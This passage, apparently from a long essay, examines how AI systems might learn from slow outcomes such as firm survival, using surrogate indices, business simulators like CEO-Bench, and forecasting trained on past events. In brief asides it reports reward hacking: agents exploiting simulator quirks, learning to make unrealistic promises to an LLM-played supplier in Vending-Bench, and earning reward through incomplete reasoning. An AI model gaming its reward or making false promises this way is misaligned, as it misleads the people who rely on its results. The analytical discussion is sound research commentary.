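The Netflix analysts used the index to judge finished experiments. A learner can also use early signals while it is still choosing what to do. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) shows this with podcast recommendations at Spotify. The reward is the number of days a user listens to a show in the 60 days after discovering it. A system that waits for this number cannot learn anything specific about a new show for two months.

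The method uses complete 60-day records of older shows to estimate how much typical listening habits vary and how strongly the first days predict the later ones. For each new show, the system starts with a range of plausible habits and narrows it every day as listeners return or stay away. It chooses shows using random draws from its current estimates, so it tries uncertain shows more often than ones that strong evidence suggests are poor.

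In simulations with 200 shows and real listening records, this learner did only slightly worse than a hypothetical one that received all 60 days of data at once. A learner that waited for the full reward lost far more in the first 60 days. A third learner, which scored each show by whether users came back on the second day, kept making serious mistakes throughout because it ignored later days.

Most of the advantage came from the old records. When the researchers replaced what the system had learned from those records with an uninformative starting point, it did about as badly as the learner that waited. It still received the same daily signals but could not predict from them what would happen by day 60.

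The paper's theory measures how much the early signals are worth. Let I be the information they carry about the rewards still to come, in natural logarithmic units. In the simplest case, the paper's upper limit on the expected loss per recommendation shrinks in proportion to e^(−I). For a single normally distributed signal that has correlation ρ with the final reward,

e^(−I) = √(1 − ρ²)

A correlation of 0.5 therefore lowers the limit by only 13%, while a correlation of 0.9 lowers it by 56%. The relevant correlation is between a show's average early signal and its average reward, so having many listeners per show helps. By the same logic, we may learn a good deal about a plan from the early results of a thousand firms, even if we would learn little from those of one.

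Spotify then tried the approach in a two-month A/B test involving hundreds of millions of users. The control group received recommendations from a system that learned only from complete 60-day records. For recently released shows, the new system led to nearly 30% more discoveries per recommendation shown and more than 50% more days of listening over the following 60 days. Across all shows on the same part of the home page, days of listening rose by 7%. Spotify later used the method for podcast recommendations generally.

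This is the best evidence that a learner can make good decisions before its outcomes arrive, though the conditions were favourable. Spotify had millions of complete records, new podcasts resemble old ones, and a 60-day wait is short enough for the company to check its predictions several times a year.

### Actions that are missing from the old data

A system that improves will eventually do things that nobody in the old data did. In *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions*, Nam, Chandak and Brunskill (2024) study this problem for policies that make a series of decisions, such as a tutoring program that gains a new kind of hint. They point out that work on surrogates usually assumes that the intervention, like a job-training course, is over by the time the early measurements are taken. A policy for running a company continues after those measurements, so a firm may look healthy after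 six months and still fail because of what the policy does in the second year.

Their solution relies on the reward depending only on the situations a policy reaches. A new drug may act in an unfamiliar way, but if it produces a blood count that doctors have seen before, old patients' records still show what such a blood count leads to. So the analyst runs the new policy for a short time and records the sequence of situations. She then predicts the long-run result from old, full-length records, giving more weight to those whose early stages resemble the new ones. The weight is

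w = P_new / P_old

where P_new and P_old are the probabilities of that early sequence under the new and old policies. A second version of the method learns how one situation leads to the next and uses this to project the new policy forward.

Nam and colleagues report that their method made more accurate predictions than earlier methods in simulations of HIV treatment, kidney dialysis and battery charging. They also cite laboratory work on real batteries in which predictions from early behaviour cut the time needed to evaluate charging methods from 500 days to 16. But a battery is much simpler than a company, and laboratories can wear out as many identical batteries as they need.

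The formula also shows that the method fails when the new policy reaches situations that never occurred under the old policies. P_old is then zero, and no weight can make up for the missing records. An AI system that runs a firm with no employees might reach such situations in its first week.

### Early signals with hidden causes

Old data can mislead even when they cover every situation. In *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023) give the example of a streaming service where people with more free time watch more and are less likely to cancel. The old data therefore show a strong link between watching and staying, but getting a busy person to watch more may do little to keep them subscribed.

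In the worst case the prediction has the wrong sign, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*. Suppose a change makes 900 loyal subscribers watch an hour more each week and makes 100 wavering subscribers watch half an hour less. Total viewing rises by 850 hours, so the index predicts fewer cancellations. But the loyal subscribers would have stayed anyway, and some of the wavering ones now leave.

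Bibaut and colleagues propose learning the link from many past experiments instead of from ordinary records. Random assignment makes free time about equal in the groups being compared, so if changes that raised viewing also raised retention, free time cannot be the explanation. Small experiments can still mislead, because a group that happens to contain keen users will score high on both measures. The researchers avoid this by randomly dividing each group and taking the early signal from one part and the long-run outcome from the other.

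They tested this on simulated data with between 45 and 2,000 groups of 100 users each. An equivalent dataset for firms, even at the smallest size, would need three-year results from 4,500 firms, all in randomised experiments. Netflix has a stock of randomised experiments for its own outcomes, which take much less time. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how the company used 123 past A/B tests to justify a new early measure, which it has since calculated for 257 tests. The analysts chose the 123 tests because they resembled future ones.

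### How often the slow outcome still has to arrive

Suppose the developer uses an index that predicts three-year survival from a firm's first six months. If she can fit it to existing records, she can correct the policy 20 times in ten years instead of three times. If she has to collect the records herself, that takes the first three years and leaves time for 14 corrections.

But the first plan chosen with the index takes three years to show its true result. By then the developer has had time for six rounds of correction, all guided by predictions that no outcome has confirmed. Errors in the index matter more under these conditions, because the system looks for plans with high predictions, and some of those predictions are high by mistake. Suppose the true effects of possible plans vary around zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the index's errors vary independently with a standard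 deviation of 4. A plan with a predicted effect of +5 then has an expected true effect of

5 × 3² / (3² + 4²) = 1.8

If the system searches harder and finds a plan with a predicted effect of +10, the expected true effect is only +3.6, so the overestimate grows from 3.2 points to 6.4.

Deliberately searching for ways to raise the index can also stop it from predicting the long-term outcome. One participant in the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues gave the example of a platform where activity on day 7 had predicted activity on day 60. A team could raise day 7 activity by notifying users every seven days, which would do little for activity on day 60. Most participants thought that an index works only for experiments like those it was built from, and that one built on old notification experiments can become outdated as notifications change.

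The developer can guard against this by letting some firms under each new plan run for the full three years. According to Sigerson and colleagues, even a few long experiments are valuable for checking an index. Learning an index entirely from experiments takes at least as many long experiments as the index has signals. She could run these at the same time, so an index with ten signals would need at least ten experiments but only one three-year wait. When the system's plans become unlike the old ones, she needs new experiments and another wait. She can complete that cycle three times in ten years.

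## Simulated years: practising in a model of the world

The developer could avoid these waits by running her experiments in a simulator, a program that takes a firm's situation and the system's latest decision and computes the next situation. She could also reset it whenever she liked. If simulating a firm's first three years took an hour, 250 successive training steps would take about ten days, instead of 750 years with real firms. She could then get both more episodes and more rounds by using more computing power. But the system would be learning about the simulator, so its lessons would help a real firm only to the extent that the simulator behaves like one.

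### Learning inside a learned model

For chess, a programmer can write the simulator from the rulebook. When nobody knows the rules, the learner can estimate them. It acts in the real environment, records what follows each action, and trains a second network to predict it. It then practises against the predictions, returns to the real environment with a better policy, and uses the new records to correct the predictions. BREMEN, the method that taught simulated robots to move in 5 to 10 deployments, works in much the same way.

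In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes an early success, EfficientZero, a program that researchers trained to play Atari video games a couple of years after AlphaZero. Patel thinks it would probably beat a person if each had two hours with a game that neither had seen before. For every step in the real game, the program plays dozens of simulated games internally. He notes that whether this makes it more sample efficient than a person depends on whether the simulated games count as samples. For outcomes that take years, they shouldn't count, because only real attempts use up calendar time.

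The developer's 700 finished firms provide only 700 survival results, but they cover about 767,000 days of operation. A network that predicts the next day from the present one can learn from all of those days, and from firms that are still running. However, firms are harder to predict than Atari games, because customers change their minds, while a game responds to the same buttons by the same rules every time.

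Patel proposes "dreaming", in which language models would write their own practice environments. Programming assistants already have a command that uses a little computing power to summarise a long session. Patel imagines another that would use a huge amount to build a "video game version" of what the model has seen at work, and then train the model's weights in it. The model could rehearse the skills a particular user needs and try out alternative strategies. If this worked, it would be a fourth way to turn computing power into ability, alongside pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer thinking at the time of use. Patel reports no experiment with it, and notes that the whole world is much harder to simulate than the game of Go.

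### Five hundred days of running a software company

Researchers at Princeton University have built CEO-Bench, which tests how well language models can run a simulated company. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes the test, in which an agent manages NovaMind, a fictional firm that sells software subscriptions. NovaMind starts with a million dollars and no customers. The score is the cash it has after 500 simulated days, and the run ends early if the balance falls below zero.

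The agent works by writing code. It sets prices, divides the advertising budget between channels and customer groups, pays for research and support, rents server capacity and negotiates with large clients. It can search 19 tables of business records and read complaints on a simulated social network. It can't see how satisfied customers are, how much they would pay or what competitors plan, so it has to infer these from cancellations and other evidence. Costs are immediate, but subscription revenue arrives only on billing days and research takes days or weeks to produce benefits.

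Fixed rules produce nearly all of the results. For example, each simulated customer has a budget and a minimum acceptable quality, which rises with the price. The customer subscribes only if

price ≤ budget and perceived quality ≥ quality required at that price

The researchers ran each of 16 models three times. The table shows the best run of each model that finished above the starting balance, alongside the result from a simple set of fixed rules that uses no language model.

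| Who ran the company | Final cash, best run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | $15.76 million | not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |

Nine other models ended their best runs with $33,000 to $365,000, and four went bankrupt in every run. The researchers roughly estimate that up to $2.2 billion was achievable.

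The fixed rules keep prices constant, spend set amounts on one customer group and adjust server capacity to recent use. They beat the models, but they had two advantages. First, the researchers tried 24 versions over the full 500 days, with the same random seed (the number that determines a simulator's chance events) as the models' runs, and reported the best. The winning rules therefore drew on about 33 simulated years of practice on this one company, while the models had no such search. Second, the rules used the simulator's own table of the most effective advertising channels, which the models had to discover. The comparison therefore partly reflects the value of resets, and we can't infer from it how well the same rules would do with a different seed, let alone in a real market.

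Early signals can also mislead. In Fable 5's best run, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 as Fable 5 paid for growth, and later rose to more than $12 million. A learner that used the cash balance as its value estimate would have scored that first month as a failure.

Fable 5's best run cost about $265 in usage fees. At that price, 512,000 runs, the number of episodes used to train the code-judging model described earlier, would cost about $136 million, not counting the training itself. Giving a million dollars each to 512,000 real firms would cost $512 billion, and each round would still take years.

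The Decoder reported earlier results that differ greatly from those in the table. Fable 5 reached $47.15 million, Opus 4.8 $27.8 million and GPT-5.5 $21.3 million, so all three beat the fixed rules. In the revised results, GPT-5.5's best run ended with $33,000. The researchers don't explain the change. They did find that results depend heavily on the software through which a model acts, since Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did worse when they worked through popular programming assistants. Scores that shift this much are weak evidence of how well a model would run an actual company.

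### Shops, start-ups and coffee roasters

Other simulated businesses have also proved hard for language models. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models run a start-up for a simulated year. Only three consistently finished with more than the $200,000 they started with. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, finished with an average of $1.27 million.

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) put 15 models in charge of a shop that buys from suppliers and sells to businesses abroad. The products, prices and delivery times come from real listings on the trading site Alibaba.com, and the trade shocks are based on actual changes in tariffs between the United States and China. The shop lost money in 51% of all runs. Strategies written by human experts used only information available to the models, and the best of these strategies earned more than twice the best model's average.

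Pan and colleagues think a live business is unsuitable as a first test, partly because losses there can't be undone. In their simulator, they can trace each gain or loss to the action that produced it, which could greatly reduce the number of episodes a learner needs. They suggest using the simulator to prepare training data. They also checked whether neglecting or misusing parts of the business could earn high scores, since a model might succeed by exploiting quirks of the simulator.

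*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) uses data from the Chinese platforms Taobao and Tmall to simulate a year of running online shops. The simulation can be reset almost exactly, since only the wording of messages differs between runs. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), from Sakana AI and the accounting firm KPMG AZSA, six language-model agents run the farms, roasters and shops of a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. The model under test manages one roaster, and a fixed model manages the other five businesses.

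All these rankings measure success inside a simulator. It would take a trial with real firms to show that a system trained there would run one any better.

### How small errors add up

How accurate does a simulator need to be? Suppose that on any given day, a simulated firm and a real firm in the same situation part ways with probability at most ε. Let H be the number of days, and let the final score lie between 0 and 1, as it does for survival. If the simulated firm never goes wrong, its score is right. If it does go wrong, its score is off by at most 1. The chance of at least one wrong day is no more than the sum of the daily chances, so the simulator's estimate of the survival rate is off by at most

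min{1, Hε}

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove this bound in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, with an extra term for mistakes in scoring the final situation. For 1,000 daily steps and ε = 0.001, the bound equals 1, so it doesn't rule out a simulator that is right 99.9% of the time each day but completely wrong about the result.

Adding up the daily chances overstates the problem a little, because it counts simulated firms that have already gone wrong again. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track the share of simulated histories that still match reality. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε of that share, so the error after H steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^H.

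| Chance of a wrong step per day (ε) | Simple bound for 1,000 days | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.010 |

An error of 0.63 is still too large to be useful, since a plan with a true survival rate of 80% could appear to have one of 17%. A policy trained in the simulator can fall short of the best policy by up to twice the bound, because the simulator may overrate the policy chosen in training and underrate the best one. To guarantee a policy within ten percentage points of the best, the developer needs an ε of about 0.00005, or one wrong day in 55 years.

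The bound is encouraging in one respect, because it turns a limit on errors over a single day, which the developer can start checking tomorrow, into a guarantee about a result three years away. But that limit, ε, has to hold in every situation a firm might reach, including rare ones for which she may have hardly any records, such as the week after the firm's main supplier collapses.

### When the errors cancel

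Lobel and Parr also show that their bound can't be improved without further assumptions. Their example has two states, one with a reward and one without, and in reality neither ever changes into the other. The simulator mistakenly gives the good state a small chance, every day, of turning into the bad one. If the states were solvency and bankruptcy, a company that never fails in reality might have a one in 1,000 chance of going bankrupt each day in the simulator. After 1,000 days, only 37% of the simulated companies would survive, although all the real ones would. The errors are all in the same direction, and no simulated company recovers from one.

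Most errors in a simulated business are milder. If the simulator's figure for each day's sales is off by $100, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, independent errors add up to about $3,200 over 1,000 days. If the figure is always $100 too high, they add up to $100,000. Some errors also fade, because a customer the simulator wrongly removes on Monday may be replaced by Friday. And if the simulator scores two plans 20 points too low, it still ranks them correctly.

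Training can undo this cancellation, because searching for the highest simulated profit favours plans whose profit the simulator overestimates. The same problem arose with the surrogate index. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the bound, in which the error also depends on how much the new policy differs from the one that produced the data. According to *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), sharper proofs can't remove the dependence on the number of steps, so improvements have to come from changing how developers train the simulator.

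The usual training aim, reproducing the records as faithfully as possible, can itself lead to bad decisions. Lee and colleagues give an example that carries over to firms. Under plan A 80% of firms survive, and under plan B 30% do. Each firm's record also contains ten irrelevant yes-or-no entries, such as whether the office was busy on a given day. The answer is "yes" 10% of the time under plan A and 90% under plan B. A very crude simulator describes each plan with a single probability for all eleven entries. The best fit is

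plan A: (0.8 + 10 × 0.1)/11 = 0.16, plan B: (0.3 + 10 × 0.9)/11 = 0.85

so the simulator always recommends the worse plan. Real simulators have far more than one number per plan, but company records really do contain a lot about daily business and a single entry about survival.

Lee and colleagues skip the simulation and train a model to pick the better option directly. They tested this on machine-learning programs, which can take hours to run. After training on 5,000 pairs of programs with known results, their model picked the better program 71.5% of the time when both were new to it. General-purpose language models were right 53 to 62% of the time on a broader set of pairs. The trained model is a value estimate, though, and the developer would need thousands of finished firms to train one the same way.

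### Reactions that nobody has had yet

Reed has two objections to practising in simulations. The first is that isolated AI systems would get better mainly at tests. His evidence is that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test in which models repair real software. His second objection, which he calls more speculative, is that the necessary data don't exist. Millions of people reveal what they want by what they buy, but they can't do this for a product that isn't yet on the market. He connects this with the economist Friedrich Hayek, though he isn't sure that he understands the argument well. If Reed is right, a more intelligent simulator wouldn't make up for the missing data.

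A theorem by Lee and colleagues seems to support Reed's objection. A prediction that a system computes from information it already has adds no evidence, so it can't improve on the best decision that this information allows. But the theorem compares ideal decision-makers, and real systems fall far short of the ideal. They can become more skilled at using known facts by practising in a simulator. AlphaZero became extremely good at chess by playing against itself, though it learned nothing about the outside world and the rules already determine which moves are best. Reed's objection applies to missing facts, and a company's fate depends on both known and missing ones. The table roughly separates the two.

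| Part of running a company | What a simulator can draw on | Time until reality corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash, wages, interest, billing | Contracts and accounting rules | Little to correct |
| Supplier prices, delivery times, seasonal demand | Records | Days to a year |
| Customers' response to a familiar change, such as a price cut | Past sales and experiments | Days to months |
| Customers' response to a new kind of product | Guesses from similar products | Weeks for first sales, years for loyalty |
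| Rivals' response to a new strategy | Guesses about their plans | Months to years |

CEO-Bench fits this division well. Its accounts are exact, and running out of money there is a mistake that would matter anywhere. But its designers found no reliable way to judge new product ideas, so they reduced the product to a single quality score, which leaves out the part that Reed says nobody can simulate. They also had to assume how rivals respond. In the standard version, a competitor's move can raise customers' expectations by 20 to 50% of the improvements the firm has made, and the task became much easier when the designers removed the competitor. A system trained in CEO-Bench would learn how much to invest against a rival whose behaviour the designers assumed.

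Language models could play the customers and rivals instead, as they do in *CoffeeBench*. Their reactions are richer than a formula's but may not resemble people's. *CEO-Bench* avoids this approach because in an earlier simulation, *Vending-Bench*, a supplier played by a language model can reward an agent for unrealistic promises. A system that practised with such a supplier thousands of times would probably learn to make them.

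Reed knew all the rules of the board game Twilight Imperium, but his plans failed because of the other players, including allies who invaded his home system. AlphaZero could learn chess by playing itself because a strategy that holds up against a perfect opponent is safe against anyone. That isn't true in a game with several players and shifting alliances, or in a market, where the best move depends on what the others want.

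The developer could train the system in thousands of simulated markets that differ in how loyal customers are and how aggressive rivals are, rather than rely on a single guess about both. The system would then learn to find out which kind of market it is in, for instance by trying a price in one town first. It would still be unprepared for a market unlike any of the simulated ones.

Some of the missing facts also take much less than three years to collect. If the developer offers a new product to a few hundred people, she learns within weeks who buys it and can add this to the simulator before training the next policy. Reed would be right that the data had to come from deployment, but each round would take weeks. Reactions that are both new and slow remain difficult, such as whether customers stay into the third year or whether a rival builds a factory in response. The simulator can contain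 only guesses about these until the first real firms are old enough to show them.

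## What pretraining and the record of the past supply

Company registers, bank files and newspapers already contain the results of decisions firms made years ago, so an AI system can learn from them without waiting. In his exchange with Richard Ngo in 2021, Christiano said it seemed realistic to collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans, though the number was a guess and he didn't say where the examples would come from. A developer who started 100 such plans a year would need 101 years to see as many results. Christiano was replying to the view that long-run consequences will be too expensive to use in training, which he gave roughly even odds.

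Language models learn part of this record before any trial and error begins. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, which includes company histories, court judgments and economic research. One page of economic history may cover a decade, because its author has picked out the few events that mattered. A model can therefore learn from text, without trial and error, that firms fail when they run out of cash.

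The past also covers conditions that the developer's own firms may not face for years. She needed about eight periods, or between 10 and 24 years, to learn whether borrowing helps on average. The last fifty years already include periods of very high and very low interest rates, but these are useful only if drift hasn't made their lessons obsolete.

### How much prior knowledge saves

Suppose a learner has a list of M candidate rules for predicting which firms will survive, such as "a firm with less than six months' cash will fail". A rule's score is the share of firms it predicts correctly. The goal is for all M estimated scores to be within ε of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ.

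For a single rule and n independent episodes, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a larger error to 2e^(−2nε²). With M rules, the chance that at least one estimate is too far off is at most M times as large. Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = δ = 0.05, a learner choosing among a million rules needs about 3,500 episodes. If pretraining has already narrowed the list to a hundred, the learner needs about 1,660. Eliminating 99.99% of the candidates removes only about half of the episodes, because the number required grows with the logarithm of M.

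This calculation assumes that every rule can be scored on every episode. If each rule needs its own trials, the total is M times larger, and shortening the list saves far more trials.

| Candidate rules | Episodes if each one scores every rule | Episodes if each rule needs its own |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 3,500 | 3.5 billion |
| 10,000 | 2,580 | 26 million |
| 100 | 1,660 | 166,000 |
| 10 | 1,200 | 12,000 |

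Forecasting fits the middle column. A forecast doesn't change whether a firm goes bankrupt, so a learner can test a million forecasting rules on the same firm's outcome. With Christiano's 10,000 examples, it could estimate each rule's score to within three percentage points.

Running a firm is closer to the case in the right-hand column. A firm that kept its prices high provides no direct evidence of what would have happened if it had cut them. If every plan needed its own trials, 10,000 examples would cover only eight plans, even at the looser margin of five points.

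Most real decisions lie between the two, because a record is evidence about every plan that would have led to the same choices. If a plan consists of ten yes-or-no decisions and past managers made each one by tossing a coin, about ten of the 10,000 firms would match any given plan. The learner can do much better if the effects of the decisions add up, since it can then study each decision separately. But a long plan with interacting parts soon has no exact precedent, and prior knowledge is most valuable for such plans. A model that can discard almost every bad plan before trying it avoids a very large number of trials. If it discards the best plan by mistake, though, later episodes can't correct the error, because they test only the plans that remain.

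### What the records leave out

The formula also assumes that the episodes are a fair sample. Published history is not a fair sample, because people write more about success. Suppose 500 firms borrow heavily and 500 don't. Of the borrowers, 100 survive, and 80 of those become famous. Of the cautious firms, 300 survive, and 20 of those become famous. If business authors write only about the 100 famous firms, 80% of their examples are borrowers. A model trained on their books would associate borrowing with success, although only 20% of the borrowers survive, compared with 60% of the cautious firms. A complete company register would correct this *survivorship bias*, but registers contain little information about what each firm decided.

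Records often omit the reasons for a decision as well. Suppose firms usually cut their prices because they are in trouble:

| | Survived after a price cut | Survived without one |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy firms | 95 of 100 | 810 of 900 |
| Firms in trouble | 450 of 900 | 40 of 100 |
| All firms | 545 of 1,000 | 850 of 1,000 |

A price cut raises survival by five points among healthy firms and by ten points among firms in trouble. If the records don't show which firms were in trouble, the learner sees only the bottom row, where price cuts seem to lower survival by more than 30 points. The bottom row would still be useful for forecasting, because a firm that has just cut its prices is more likely to fail.

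Reed makes a more basic argument, that for most tasks the text models learn from contains descriptions, commentary and advice, but not the steps by which someone did the task. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He tests this with the card game Dominion, which has plenty of strategy advice online, and finds that Claude writes well about the game but isn't great at playing it. He thinks better sample efficiency wouldn't help where there is no relevant data.

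Reed's exception is programming, where the text is the work itself. A software project's version history can preserve every change for ten years, often with the programmer's explanation. It also includes later repairs, so a learner can trace problems back to design choices made years earlier, with a nearly full record of the steps in between.

Lending has good logs too. A bank can keep the application for a five-year loan, the officer's decision and every monthly payment, and a large bank has far more than 10,000 such loans. But the bank's files don't show whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Many other companies have emails, accounts and minutes that would fill in some of the steps Reed finds missing. AI companies can't easily get the data for those tasks, even though it exists. Reed thinks that organisations with such data have more bargaining power than they realise.

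Some records show what happened under both options. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) gives a model a research goal and two ideas for reaching it, and trains the model to predict which one did better. This task is much closer to choosing between business plans than ordinary forecasting is. Research allows such comparisons because different teams can try different ideas on the same problem, whereas two firms rarely face the same market. The first attempts at reinforcement learning failed because the model learned to earn reward with incomplete reasoning, so the researchers trained it on examples of complete reasoning before returning to reinforcement learning.

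### Training on forecasts with known answers

Forecasting is the area where developers have most directly used past outcomes for reinforcement learning. They give a model a question about an event that has already happened, let it see only information from before the event, and reward it according to the result. The usual measure is the *Brier score*,

(p − y)²

where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

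This setup allows the resets that real firms lack. The model can attempt the same question several times because no attempt affects the event. The setup also removes the wait between rounds. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,120 events taken from news reports, with four attempts at each event, in 160 sequential batches of 32 events. If they had waited three weeks for the outcomes of each batch, training would have taken more than nine years.

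The delays in that experiment ranged from days to several weeks. Training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, and a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211. Training also roughly halved the difference between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right.

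*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that trained a model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and about 100,000 questions that a program had generated. The average of seven forecasts from the trained model scored 0.190 on 1,265 later questions. OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202, and Polymarket's prices scored 0.151. In a simulation, betting one share on every question would have earned the model $52 on a stake of $433. Its advantage came almost entirely from questions on which the market was unsure.

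The team also found that a common version of GRPO makes forecasters overconfident. This version divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model makes two attempts, answering 90% and 100%. If the event happens, the 100% answer is better by 0.01. If it doesn't, the 90% answer is better by 0.19. On average, the 90% answer therefore wins:

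0.1 × 0.19 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.01

Dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size. The 100% answer then scores better nine times out of ten and worse the tenth time, by the same amount each time, so training pushes the model towards false certainty. With the division, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. The same distortion could affect any training on outcomes that depend partly on luck, such as whether a firm survives.

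A single outcome can also support several forecasts. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a model forecast the same event on different dates, each time searching only the news available by then. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. The model's Brier score on later events fell from 0.731 to 0.626, whereas assigning every answer the same probability would have scored 0.771. These scores are on a different scale from those for yes-or-no questions, because many of the questions had more than two possible answers. Training on several dates worked better than training on one. A developer could similarly ask for a forecast at the end of each year of a firm's life, but forecasts about one firm share the same final result, so they contain less information than forecasts about different firms.

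*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) has the longest stated delays of these four experiments, from 7 to 90 days. The researchers trained a small model on 2,113 Polymarket questions and let it search for its own evidence. It scored 0.254 on 265 later questions, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so neither model showed much skill on this measure. The questions were hard because the researchers had left out any where the market price put one answer above 90%, but the market's prices still scored 0.189.

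Some questions in the 2025 experiment may have had delays of more than 90 days, because Turtel and colleagues picked each forecast date at random between a question's opening and its scheduled close. Among the experiments that state their delays, *Future-as-Label* provides the clearest evidence of skill, but its delays were at most several weeks. Finding out whether a firm survives three years takes twelve times as long as resolving a 90-day question. The headline scores combine short and long delays, so they don't measure how quickly skill declines as delays grow.

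The need for reliable scoring also limits the supply of questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses a language model to turn news articles into questions. The model's instructions require a non-numeric answer of at most three words that appears verbatim in the article and leaves no room for dispute. These rules favour events like appointments and election results, and would rarely allow a question about whether a housing policy worked.

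### When the model already knows what happened

A test on past events, or *backtest*, measures forecasting only if the model hasn't already learned the results. A model trained on news from 2024 may recall whether a country was in recession at the end of 2023 rather than predict it. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) calls this temporal knowledge leakage. Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't work, because language models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge dates from after the chosen day. Using the developer's stated training cut-off is safer but not foolproof. *OracleProto* (2026) cites research showing that the effective cut-off varies between topics.

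Comparing a model's accuracy on events before and after its cut-off gives some idea of how much leakage inflates its accuracy. But a model also legitimately knows less about events further past its cut-off, so leakage may not explain the whole difference. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) separates the two effects and accounts for how hard each question was, for instance by using the crowd's forecast at the time.

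Searches can leak as well, because web pages often carry the wrong date. Afifi and colleagues block betting sites, discard pages dated after the forecast, and have another language model check every remaining result. This can leave the forecaster with little evidence. In one published run, the model had to estimate in June 2026 the probability that Donald Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filter rejected both pages it tried to open, including a Wikipedia article about events in 2018, and the model resorted to searching for statements from the 2024 election campaign. It answered 20%, and the meeting didn't take place.

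Leakage also limits how developers can reuse the record. In their 2025 experiment, Turtel and colleagues trained their model on the questions only once, in date order, because on a second pass it would have learned the answers instead of how to forecast. By contrast, a model can usefully attempt the same mathematics problem two million times.

Even the choice of questions can reveal answers. If a question asks whether something will happen before 2030 and its result is already known in 2026, the answer is almost certainly yes. The same problem arises when a model is trained to predict whether firms will survive three years. If the result for a firm founded 18 months ago is already known, that firm must have failed. Training on every result available so far would therefore teach the model that young firms fail. To avoid this, the developer has to wait to train on firms founded in the same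 period until three years after the last of them was founded.

The simplest protection is to use only events from after the model's cut-off, as Ye and colleagues did. Their model came out in July 2025, and their training forecasts ran from August 2025 to February 2026. For slow outcomes, however, this rule brings back the wait that using past events was supposed to avoid. If a model's training text ends in October 2025, only one year of later events is available by October 2026, so no completed three-year forecast period falls entirely after the cut-off. If the developer uses a firm founded in 2023, the training text may not show whether the firm survived until 2026, but it may well describe how the first two years went.

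One way to avoid this problem is to train models only on text from before a given date. *DatedGPT* (2026) is a family of twelve small models, trained from scratch on text ending in successive years from 2013 to 2024. The 2013 model could make three-year forecasts without hindsight for firms founded at any time from 2014 to late 2023. In tests that used 61,000 news headlines to predict share returns, hindsight added 0.264 percentage points per standard deviation to the premium for models whose training text covered the test period. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes the accuracy of such time-limited models as a conservative lower bound, because it is what remains after removing leakage.

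But these models are much weaker than the best current ones. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens, and came within a few percentage points of leading open models of similar size on standard tests. Models that run companies in simulations are far more capable. Less text also survives from earlier periods. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model with a cut-off early enough to allow forecasts over a century, and notes that such cut-offs are hard to enforce. Another model, with a stated cut-off of 1930, had picked up information about the president in 1936.

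A developer therefore has to choose between a capable model with little clean history after its cut-off and a weaker model with a lot of it. She could use the weaker model to test whether training on old three-year outcomes improves later three-year forecasts, and then apply the same method to the stronger model. She would have to assume that the method works equally well for both.

### People forecasting 25 years ahead

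There is some evidence that people can forecast over decades, but the record is poor. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, studied past forecasts of ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to check, and few gave a probability.

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) had better data. Philip Tetlock asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The second group also forecast changes to national borders. The last outcomes were known in 2022. The table gives the forecasters' Brier scores and those of two simple rules. One always predicts no change, and the other always predicts the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

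| Subject and delay | No change | True frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
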